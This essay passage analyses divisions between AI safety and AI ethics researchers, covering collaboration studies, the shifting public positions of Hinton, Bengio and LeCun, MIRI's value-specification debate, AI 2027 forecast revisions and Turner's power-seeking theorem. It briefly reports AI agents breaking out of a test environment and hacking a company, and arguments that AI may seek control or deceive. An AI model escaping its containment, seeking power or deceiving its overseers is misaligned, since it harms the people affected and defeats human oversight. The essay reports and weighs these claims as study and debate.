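If camp loyalty affects what researchers say, one might expect few of them to work with the other side. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration between the two sides using papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers. They report that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links joined authors with the same label. Chains of at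 most five co-authorship links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

The gap is real, but some of the paper's more dramatic figures are weak evidence of it. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the two groups, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of that concentration comes from how AI researchers write papers in general, with a few very prolific people connecting everyone else. Also, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers in the collection had a mixed record, which is hard to reconcile with a field cleanly divided in two.

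Because the two fields share so many themes, Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between them are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, give reason to doubt that inference. They compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from safety laboratories, individual researchers and an earlier collection. They found shared concerns, including transparency, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but the two fields often do different work on the same topic. Ethics researchers usually study explanations so that people can understand or challenge decisions about them, while safety researchers try to read a model's internal workings to prevent failures. Methods that involve affected people in design are common in ethics papers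 and almost absent from safety papers. Researchers with such different skills might never write together even if they admired each other.

The abstracts have also grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound the same. If the convergence is real, research topics were moving closer while the public quarrel grew louder.

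Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the camps deal with each other. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they refuse to discuss their differences. In compartmentalised coexistence, they share conferences but talk past one another, often agreeing that one group will handle fairness and the other alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer, people map their disagreements openly and cooperate where possible. Under disengagement or coexistence, an outsider would find hardly any concessions, even if nobody had been threatened. Confrontation is the pattern most likely to involve coalition pressure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it can crowd out mixed or uncertain positions and put off newcomers, but they did not measure these effects. They also acknowledge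 that the main causes of confrontation may be funding and social ties, which their data do not cover.

Wang draws on work by Ahmed and colleagues on the AI safety community's epistemic culture, meaning its shared ways of producing and judging knowledge. Many members arrive through student groups, online forums and career advice from people already inside, and the community makes its own forecasts, circulates its own papers and runs its own prize competitions. A newcomer may thus get friends, job leads and estimates of the danger from the same few hundred people. This could discourage dissent, but it could equally be how any young field trains its members, and a shared belief formed this way may still be correct. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that scholars have not studied the ethics community in comparable depth, so nobody can say which camp is more closed.

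Separate networks make coalition pressure easier to apply, because a researcher whose co-authors and referees all belong to one camp has more to lose by helping the other. But they do not show that anyone applies it. Better evidence would come from pairs of researchers from opposite camps who wrote papers together before March 2023. If these pairs stopped afterwards, while pairs from equally distant specialties with no public quarrel continued, the difference in subject matter could not explain why they stopped.

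Bristow and colleagues object to sorting people into two groups. Researchers also disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies should release powerful models openly and whether the power of AI firms threatens democracy, and a person's answer to one of these questions often fails to predict their answers to the others. Both stereotyped camps distrust technology companies and support many of the same rules. In the conference summary of their paper, *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)*, Bristow and colleagues urge researchers to act as "surprising validators", people who say publicly when the other side is right. They hope this will reduce pluralistic ignorance, but they do not estimate how common it is among AI researchers.

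## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: shared field, different public positions

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on deep learning, the method of training neural networks that today's chatbots depend on. In 2025 all three received the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, according to *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation between LeCun and James Manyika. By then Hinton and Bengio were warning governments that AI could end humanity, while LeCun was dismissing the idea.

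The three know the same research, so differences in evidence probably explain less of their disagreement than of most disagreements. But Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and LeCun at Meta until late 2025, while Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal. If employers or friends shaped what they said, their statements should have changed at about the time they changed jobs or friends. With only three people, though, a match in timing could easily be a coincidence.

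### Safety talk before 2023

Before 2023, a machine-learning researcher who talked about AI escaping human control risked looking foolish. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), a profile of Hinton, his University of Toronto colleague David Duvenaud recalled that when he began to specialise in AI safety about two years earlier, he worried that AI companies, which wanted fast programmers, would not hire his students. He also worried about losing opportunities himself if he came across as an "end-of-the-world street-corner guy". Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the pause letter, said that as late as 2022 people would have thought you insane for raising the subject. Bengio, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), called such questions "once-marginal".

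These men were all looking back and wanted the subject taken more seriously, but some of the mockery is on record from the time. In early 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave a mocking prize, the Luddite Award, to people it described as "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". Around the same time Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of extinction by AI to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars".

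With his joke, Ng was also arguing that the danger was too remote for anyone to work on yet. Researchers had reasons to agree. Marvin Minsky of MIT had predicted in the 1960s that machines would take over nearly every kind of intellectual work within a generation, and they had not. In the 2010s, people who built AI products saw every day how far they were from general intelligence. Much of the laughter was probably sincere. Duvenaud's account shows that a researcher could expect to be penalized for disagreeing, but he went into AI safety anyway, and nobody counted the researchers who decided against it.

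### Hinton and Google

Hinton was gloomy about AI long before he left Google. In *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Raffi Khatchadourian describes Hinton and Bostrom talking at the end of a conference. In the exchange, which the blog New Savanna (2015) reprinted, Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070", placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless", and said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He also told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton had worked for Google since 2013, so his job did not stop him from saying this to a reporter.

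In early 2023 Hinton changed his mind about whether brains are better than computers, and about how soon AI might surpass people. He had been trying to design networks that used less electricity. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, while by one estimate ChatGPT used enough power for more than 30,000 homes. But as his designs became more like brains, they worked less well. He concluded that he had underrated an advantage of digital systems. Thousands of copies of one model can learn from different data and pass what they learn directly to each other, whereas people have to explain it in words. For 50 years he had assumed that the brain would stay ahead for the foreseeable future. "I suddenly decided I was wrong," he told Toronto Life. He now thought AI might become smarter than people in perhaps five to 20 years.

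Hinton's concession was a full one, and he gave a technical reason for it that other researchers could examine. He made it in similar words elsewhere that spring. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines will be more intelligent than people.

Hinton's departure from Google became public at the start of May 2023. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He denied wanting to criticise the company and added that it had "acted very responsibly". The paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* still gives a wish to criticise Google as his main reason for leaving.

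In a September 2025 interview that Ma (2026) quotes in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, Hinton also denied that he had quit in order to speak freely. He said he left because he was 75, could no longer program as well as before and wanted to retire. Since he was leaving anyway, he thought he could also discuss the dangers.

The two accounts give different reasons for Hinton's departure, but in both he could speak more easily afterwards. This is what we would expect from the ordinary constraints of employment, since anything a senior employee says about danger affects the firm. It does not show that he had been hiding a long-held belief. By his own account, his view had changed only a few months before he resigned, and he had already told a magazine in 2015 that controlling a superior intelligence would be hard. He later became more critical of the industry,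 saying in August 2025 that AI companies cared more about short-term profits than about long-term consequences. This may be a delayed effect of leaving or a response to what the companies had done since.

The evidence of pressure from friends is more direct. Before Hinton went public, Aaron Brindle, who had long handled his press at Google, gently warned him that joining the doomsayers could overshadow his achievements. Other friends and colleagues also feared for his legacy. But Roger Grosse, a Toronto professor who also worked for Anthropic, urged him to speak up. Hinton said he did not really care about his legacy: "The best thing you can do with a good reputation is squander it."

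In Kuran's model, a person who cares almost nothing about reputation will state a private view no matter how few others share it. Hinton at 75 was close to that case. His candour is a poor guide to what younger colleagues feel able to say, because a 30-year-old researcher on a short contract cares more about reputation.

Hinton's position in late 2026 was similar but more urgent. In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). In early November he said that people might have been better off never developing AI, and that it could cause a large incident within about a year, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems (Booth, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). Later that month he saw a "significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity (Kennedy, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence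 warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026). He had earlier put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent once superintelligence exists.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) paraphrases Hinton as saying, at a lecture in Toronto the same month, that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become smarter than people. If the paraphrase is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark to Bostrom that he was hopeless. People who change their minds can remember the change as sharper than it was, and the older interview is a better guide to what Hinton used to think than his later memory.

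### Bengio on looking the other way

Before 2023, Bengio worked more on AI ethics than on AI safety. He worked on the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, published in 2018, and led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, from 2020 to 2022. He also researched ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. In August 2023 he published an essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, about why he had given so little thought to catastrophe.

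Bengio read and evaluated a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains how machines more capable than people might escape human control. He understood the reasoning but thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He continued to feel good about his research, "somehow looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe.

Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, though he thought its makers had probably changed little apart from using more computing power and more or better data. He had been trying to add this ability to neural networks himself, and had spent over two years on a new method that might do it. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between five and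 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, and signed the pause letter. He also wrote "I now believe that I was wrong and short-sighted" about his earlier neglect of how people might misuse his work.

Bengio found the change unpleasant. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally hard for people who had built a career and an identity around doing something useful for humanity. A BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, a word he says he never used. Speaking that August for TIME's profile *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared the change to learning that you have "been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

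Few leading scientists have described their own motivated reasoning so openly. Bengio says he feared finding out that his work was harmful, so his account concerns what he believed rather than what he was willing to say. He does not say that he feared his colleagues or kept a private opinion to himself. His account resembles Kahan's identity-protective reasoning, except that Bengio was protecting his self-respect more than his place in a group. His colleagues may still have made this reasoning easier, because arguments for setting the risk aside were already common among AI researchers.

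He also gives an explanation that doesn't involve bias, which is that somebody who expects human-level AI in a century or two can reasonably leave the problem to others. After ChatGPT led him to shorten his estimate, his concern grew within a few months, which suggests that any resistance he had was not very strong. The essay doesn't show how much of his earlier calm came from the long estimate and how much from wanting to feel good about his work. The two may also have been connected, since someone who is comfortable has less reason to question a reassuring forecast.

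Bengio's account also calls for caution because he wrote it after changing his mind, when he was bound to see his earlier self as blind. His theory that human nature makes researchers brush aside frightening thoughts is also convenient for his new side, since it makes LeCun's calm look like an example of that tendency and his arguments seem hardly worth answering. LeCun could reply that Bengio now has a motive to protect his new identity as a man who warns the world.

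Bengio asked people who had taken strong positions on either side, "including myself of course!", to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He criticised both people who were certain of doom and those who ridiculed other views as science fiction. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he had written that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He deserves some extra trust for volunteering an unflattering fact about himself and applying it to his present views too. His essay is good evidence that such feelings can affect a very able researcher, but he can't know how much they changed his own estimates, let alone anyone else's.

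Bengio's employer explains little about the change in his public position, since he stayed in the same job. He spoke out in March 2023, weeks before Hinton left Google.

Bengio's later work has tied him more closely to the safety camp. In November 2023 he became chair of what is now the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI for governments, and TIME called him "a sober voice on extreme risks". In July 2024 he published an essay answering common arguments against taking AI safety seriously, including that the West must race to stay ahead of China. The following year he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own. He therefore now has staff, funding and a reputation that depend partly on the danger being real, but he did not have these ties when he changed his mind. In November 2026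 he was still giving the same warning, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

### LeCun at Meta and afterwards

LeCun rejected the fear of an AI takeover years before ChatGPT. Discussing the worry that a machine's goals might not match ours, he compared choosing those goals to writing laws for people on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019. That same year, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that humans got theirs from evolution. Toronto Life quotes him as saying that AI systems will have no destructive "emotions" unless people build them in, and that he does not see why anyone would want to.

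LeCun also doubted that today's language models would grow into human-level AI. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a 2023 conversation in which he opposed the pause, he argued that they cannot plan or predict the consequences of their actions because they learn from text and have no working picture of the physical world.

Even so, the events that moved Hinton and Bengio may have moved LeCun a little. In July 2023 Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that recent advances had led many top researchers, "including us three", to revise their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). This is Bengio's account of LeCun's view, not LeCun's own. If it is right, all three agreed that progress had been faster than they expected, but LeCun saw no reason to be more afraid because he thinks AI will want only what its designers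 give it, even if it arrives early.

Meta had an obvious interest in this message because it released its Llama language models for free download, and governments that feared extinction might have restricted that. LeCun had worked there since 2013, first as head of its AI research laboratory and from 2018 as chief AI scientist. He made both his 2019 and 2023 statements as a Meta employee, so they don't show what he would have said without the job.

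LeCun's statements about language models are more revealing because they went against Meta's interests. Meta was spending heavily on these models while LeCun, its chief AI scientist, told audiences they were a dead end. He told the *Financial Times*, in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, that people at Meta would have liked him to stop. He refused, citing "my integrity as a scientist". This is his own flattering account of a dispute with a former employer, but his public criticism of language models during those years confirms the main part of it.

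LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. Within a month he was raising money for a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion (Smith, 2025). He then spoke more frankly about Meta, admitting that the published test results for Llama 4, its main language model of 2025, had been misleading. One would expect this change if working for Meta had restrained what he said about subjects that affected its reputation.

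LeCun's position on extinction stayed the same. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all". He called effective altruism, a philosophical movement many of whose members fear AI, "super toxic" and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". He thought it "incredibly destructive", and the worst marketing imaginable, for the heads of AI companies to say that their products could kill everyone. He disagrees about the marketing with the critics in the AI ethics camp who think such talk is good publicity for those companies.

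So Meta was probably not the source of LeCun's calm about extinction. The test is weaker than it looks, however, because he still has an interest in AI development continuing. AMI Labs is building the kind of system that he says must replace language models, and a general slowdown would threaten it as much as it would Meta.

His emphasis does seem to vary with the opponent. In May 2026 he made his case against language models in Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). The programme's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, lists among his claims that such models are "intrinsically unsafe". Park's *Yann LeCun: AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction* (2026), a Korean news report, says that when he argued against a slowdown in Seoul that October, he said that developers could fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers,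 and that with proper standards AI development was safer than building a jet aircraft. The two statements are compatible if he meant in May that language models are worse than his alternative and in October that they are still manageable. In Gieryn's account, the physicist Tyndall also chose between true descriptions of science depending on his opponent. In Seoul LeCun also made an exception for mathematics and software to his claim that current AI only reproduces what people already know.

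### Reading the same incident

New evidence may do little to bring the three together. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun had "zero concerns" about this. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he blamed the people who had designed a leaky container. An OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar complaint that week about the laboratories' weak security.

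In 2023 Hinton said that an AI system must be free to choose intermediate steps to be useful, and that gaining more control helps with almost any goal. A system could therefore seek control without any emotion, just because someone gave it a task. On this view, the same facts are alarming, because agents that hack a company while doing what they were asked are a small example of the problem.

Both men can accept every reported detail of the incident and still disagree about whether better containers will be enough when the systems inside are much more capable. A failure of bad containers cannot settle that question, so LeCun's reply is weak evidence of coalition pressure. He had held the underlying view since at least 2019, and no one had asked him beforehand what kind of incident would change it.

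Other senior scientists with different employers share his view. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at a French public research institute, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in Cerf's interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026). He had been criticising the way people talk about AI since at least 2019. The interview presents him as dissenting from an alarm that had spread through Silicon Valley within weeks. If that is right, by autumn 2026 a sceptic in those circles could expect some of the disapproval that Duvenaud had once feared from the opposite side.

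### New allies

People disagree about how much to trust a scientist who changes sides. Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia who advises Google DeepMind, called Hinton's warning a "thunderclap" because people in the debate so rarely switch. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, doubted the credibility of people who go from praising AI to warning about it, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Clune's view is reasonable if the person lost friends and standing and got little in return, but Gebru's doubt has more force if a new group was ready to praise them.

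Hinton did win approval for speaking out. Within months he had more than a thousand interview requests, a long dinner with Canada's prime minister and offers of paid speeches. In November 2026 he shared a stage with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent member of the safety camp. But Hinton had expected much less attention than he received, and nearly all of these rewards came after he had spoken. They therefore cannot easily explain why he changed his mind, though they might help explain why he still holds his new view.

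Hinton's statements do not seem to have moved towards those of his new allies over time, as they should have if the allies were influencing him. Christiano told the Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, but Hinton has given no such date. In 2025 he said that people who say what is going to happen are "just being silly". In 2023 he thought it would be "hopeless" for people to keep control if machines wanted it, but in November 2026 he said that there was still a lot we could do to prevent the worst. He has also disagreed with part of the safety camp, telling Kennedy that he was glad of Anthropic's warnings but unconvinced by its argument that it must press on in case China gets there first. This comparison is rough, because it relies on a few quotations and interviewers ask different questions.

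Hinton joked about which of the three prizewinners to believe, saying, "I would go for the supermajority." Two against one would be weak evidence even if the votes were independent, and Hinton's and Bengio's were not. Hinton was Bengio's mentor, and Bengio credits in his essay a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023 with clearly explaining why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman.

On the reading most favourable to LeCun, he had a technical theory that gave him no reason for alarm, and he stuck to it under two employers while his friends took up a new cause. The dates fit this reading, but they also fit the possibility that changing his mind has become very hard, since he would now have to agree with people he has called deluded. Hinton never had that difficulty, because he had told Bostrom in 2015 that he was himself hopeless about AI.

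In the May 2026 interview, LeCun predicted that by early 2027 the industry would recognise that it must move beyond language models. If it does not, he will have a clear occasion to say that he was wrong about the technology. Hinton and Bengio would have less to retract if he proved right, because they fear any system much more intelligent than people, including the kind LeCun is trying to build.

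## What researchers who warn of catastrophe have conceded

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in a direction the AI safety camp welcomed. A harder test of the camp's candour is how its members respond when evidence or argument goes against something they have long told the public.

### The genie that knows what you mean

One of the camp's oldest claims is that people would find it very hard to tell a machine what they want. The claim comes largely from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out because the wish specified her distance from the building but not her safety. Yudkowsky argued that human judgements of good and bad depend on far more conditions than anyone puts into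 a wish. MIRI's writers feared that a powerful machine would pursue whatever incomplete goal its programmers gave it.

GPT-4 does not behave like a genie that grants wishes too literally. A user who asks it how to get someone out of a fire doesn't have to add that the person should survive. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) argues that MIRI's researchers should therefore think making AI safe is easier than they once thought.

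Barnett distinguishes between a machine understanding what people value, reliably telling them which outcomes they would count as good, and caring about bringing those outcomes about. He agrees that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His argument concerns the second ability, which MIRI called value identification. It is separate from understanding because a machine could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gives sensible answers to moral questions and generally does what its users mean. Barnett concludes that it is close to an average person at value identification, at least in text, and that MIRI had expected this to be hard.

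Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger thought their critics had misunderstood them. According to Barnett, who admits that his summary is a caricature, they answered that the hard part had always been making a machine care about human values, and that GPT-4 offers no evidence about that. This is a restatement, so it needs to be checked against the original texts.

The worry that an AI might understand its makers' intentions without caring about them is older than GPT-4. In a 2017 research agenda, MIRI's researchers wrote that a system clever enough to work out those intentions would still have to be designed to pursue them. They compared it to humans, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. But in the same passage they also called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable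 form. Soares had written in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He thought the scene fairly realistic for a fictional picture of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

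Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* gave the reply its slogan, but Barnett reads it as another warning about incomplete instructions. The machine in the essay understands what its programmers meant but keeps maximising the flawed goal they typed in, because nothing in its code makes it pursue what they meant instead.

MIRI's researchers had expected two hard problems, stating a goal and making a machine adopt it. Evidence that the first is easier than expected should lower anyone's estimate of the total difficulty, though perhaps not by much. Soares says he has long thought that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all.

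Bensinger and Soares each made a partial concession. Bensinger wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-4 before it could match humans at science, and he called this "an update to some of our models of AI". The admission matters because Barnett suspects that the old pessimism assumed machines would master language only just before they became superhuman, leaving no time to use that skill to make them safe. In 2010 Yudkowsky had approved of another commenter's quip that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Soares agreed that one possible support for the old argument, that humanity would be completely foreign to the machine, does not apply to language models, but added that he did not particularly recall anyone arguing it.

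They may have been right to keep their conclusion. Small flaws in a goal do more damage the harder a machine pursues it, so a system that is harmless when it drafts emails could still go wrong if it had the power to reshape an economy. Barnett anticipated the objection that human-level judgement might not be good enough. He replied that Yudkowsky's own standard was low, since Yudkowsky had written that he was asking only for an AI that would not kill everyone. He also offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do.

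The discussion went badly, and readers who reviewed the post later disagreed about why. One blamed Barnett's confrontational tone. Another made the full concession that Bensinger and Soares had not, writing that in 2007 "we" thought it impossible to extract human values safely in a convenient form, and that by 2023 "we" had learned otherwise. This reader chose "we" partly to calm the defensive reactions, and complained that Yudkowsky had since added a disclaimer to his parable "implausibly denying that it is an AI parable". A third reported that Yudkowsky now presents the parable as a point about how long a full description of human values would be. A passage in the parable gives this narrower reading some support, but the reading leaves out that Yudkowsky elsewhere used the complexity of human values as a premise for expecting safe AI to be much harder to build.

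Fear of their allies seems an unlikely reason for Yudkowsky and his colleagues to have conceded so little, because they were among the people whose approval others in the camp wanted. A wish to protect a long record of being right is a better explanation. The reader who wrote "we" suggested that people in middle age simply forget having changed their minds. Barnett conceded about as little as his opponents. A year later he wrote that he had been careless with his language and had made a mistake by replying within MIRI's framing, but that he stood by the content.

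### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, both within 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills everybody by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

Many readers took the title as a prediction. The forecasters explained in a note that November that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event has an even chance of happening. It falls later than the most likely year when long delays are possible. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2028.

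The milestones also changed between forecasts. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that a company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply. An automated coder is good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

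| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Somewhat after 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The most damaging forecast came in December, when Kokotajlo wrote on X that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that superintelligence was now forecast for 2034, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* presented the change as a reprieve. In late January the authors published a correction. As Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises it, they had never been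 confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. This restatement is more credible than MIRI's because Lifland's 2030 estimate was on record, but putting 2027 in the scenario's title made people likely to remember that year.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and put progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, but they thought that was a worse indicator and led with the less flattering figure.

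By April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from their group, the AI Futures Project, opens with a reminder that they had promised to update in both directions. Much of the change came from measurements by the research group METR of how long a coding task AI can complete, judged by the time a person would need. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from every five and a half months to every four. He also lowered his requirement for an automated coder from tasks that would take a person three years to tasks that would take one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. The second change is a judgement, and a suspicious reader could say it makes his forecast easier to fulfil.

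*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) includes a simple calculation of when coding might be fully automated. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making a leading company's programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working unaided. He also guessed that the gain doubles every five months, and that coding becomes fully automated when programmers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to spring 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.04 times, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the gain starts at 0.04 and the same calculation points to spring 2030, two years later.

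With that much room, forecasters could reach almost any date that suited them without noticing. The authors admitted in a footnote that they might have chosen inputs "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They had tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, and they disclosed the one case in which Lifland had looked first. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because three methods of calculation gave nearly the same date. That agreement would be stronger evidence if a different person had chosen the inputs for each method.

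In the August update, the AI Futures Project also fully conceded some points. China had not pulled its AI projects together as the scenario described for mid-2026, and leading companies had not reached the level of security the scenario assumed. The project called its forecast of public attention to AI "our biggest predictive error", though it also wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey to measure it.

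METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would come before 2029. The forecasters warned that they had written the update quickly and might have made modelling errors, and asked readers for corrections.

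Outsiders used the revisions selectively. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, wrote that the people who warned about AI had been right for ten years and that the world was now five months ahead of their scariest predictions. The five months refer only to how much AI speeds up AI research, as estimated at one company. Three months earlier, the same forecasters had put overall progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wrote in September that most predictions by people in AI had been wrong and that working in the industry made them less reliable. Ball was criticising AI insiders in general, at a time when this particular forecast was recovering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions to the November update and still included a section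 headed "There Are Many Skeptics".

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from a forecasting group that had expected slower progress from the start. It reports that the AI 2027 authors drifted towards the group's more conservative dates during 2025 and that Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in early 2026. People who shift their dates only to please allies would not have lengthened their forecasts when doing so gave their opponents something to publicize. The later shortening followed new measurements. Both changes look like ordinary responses to evidence, although their allies would also have preferred the second.

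In August they also specified that their forecasts, previously vague on this point, describe what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. That is a sensible thing to forecast, but if governments or companies slow development even a little and 2027 passes quietly, the forecasters and their critics will be able to argue about whether the forecast failed.

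### Alex Turner's theorem and his estimate

Alex Turner conceded a point more central to the safety camp's case. In 2021 he and several colleagues published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which proves that in many simple decision problems, most goals give a perfect planner a reason to keep its options open. Suppose a machine can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, staying on is best for three goals in four. Resources are useful for most goals for the same reason. Safety researchers cited the theorem as mathematical support for the fear that advanced AI would try to take control.

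In 2024 Turner objected to this use of his work in an essay called *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong*. The theorem counts possible goals and assumes a machine that pursues one of them perfectly. Training does not pick goals at random or produce perfect planners, so the count is weak evidence of how trained networks will behave. He made a similar objection to the argument that AI will probably be deceptive because there are more ways for it to be deceptive than honest. The theorem is still true, but Turner had given up its best-known application, as some of the camp's critics wanted. This was nearly a full concession, and it was rare because Turner had written the original result himself.

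Turner did not claim to have shown that AI is safe. He also set aside systems that companies deliberately train to act on their own.

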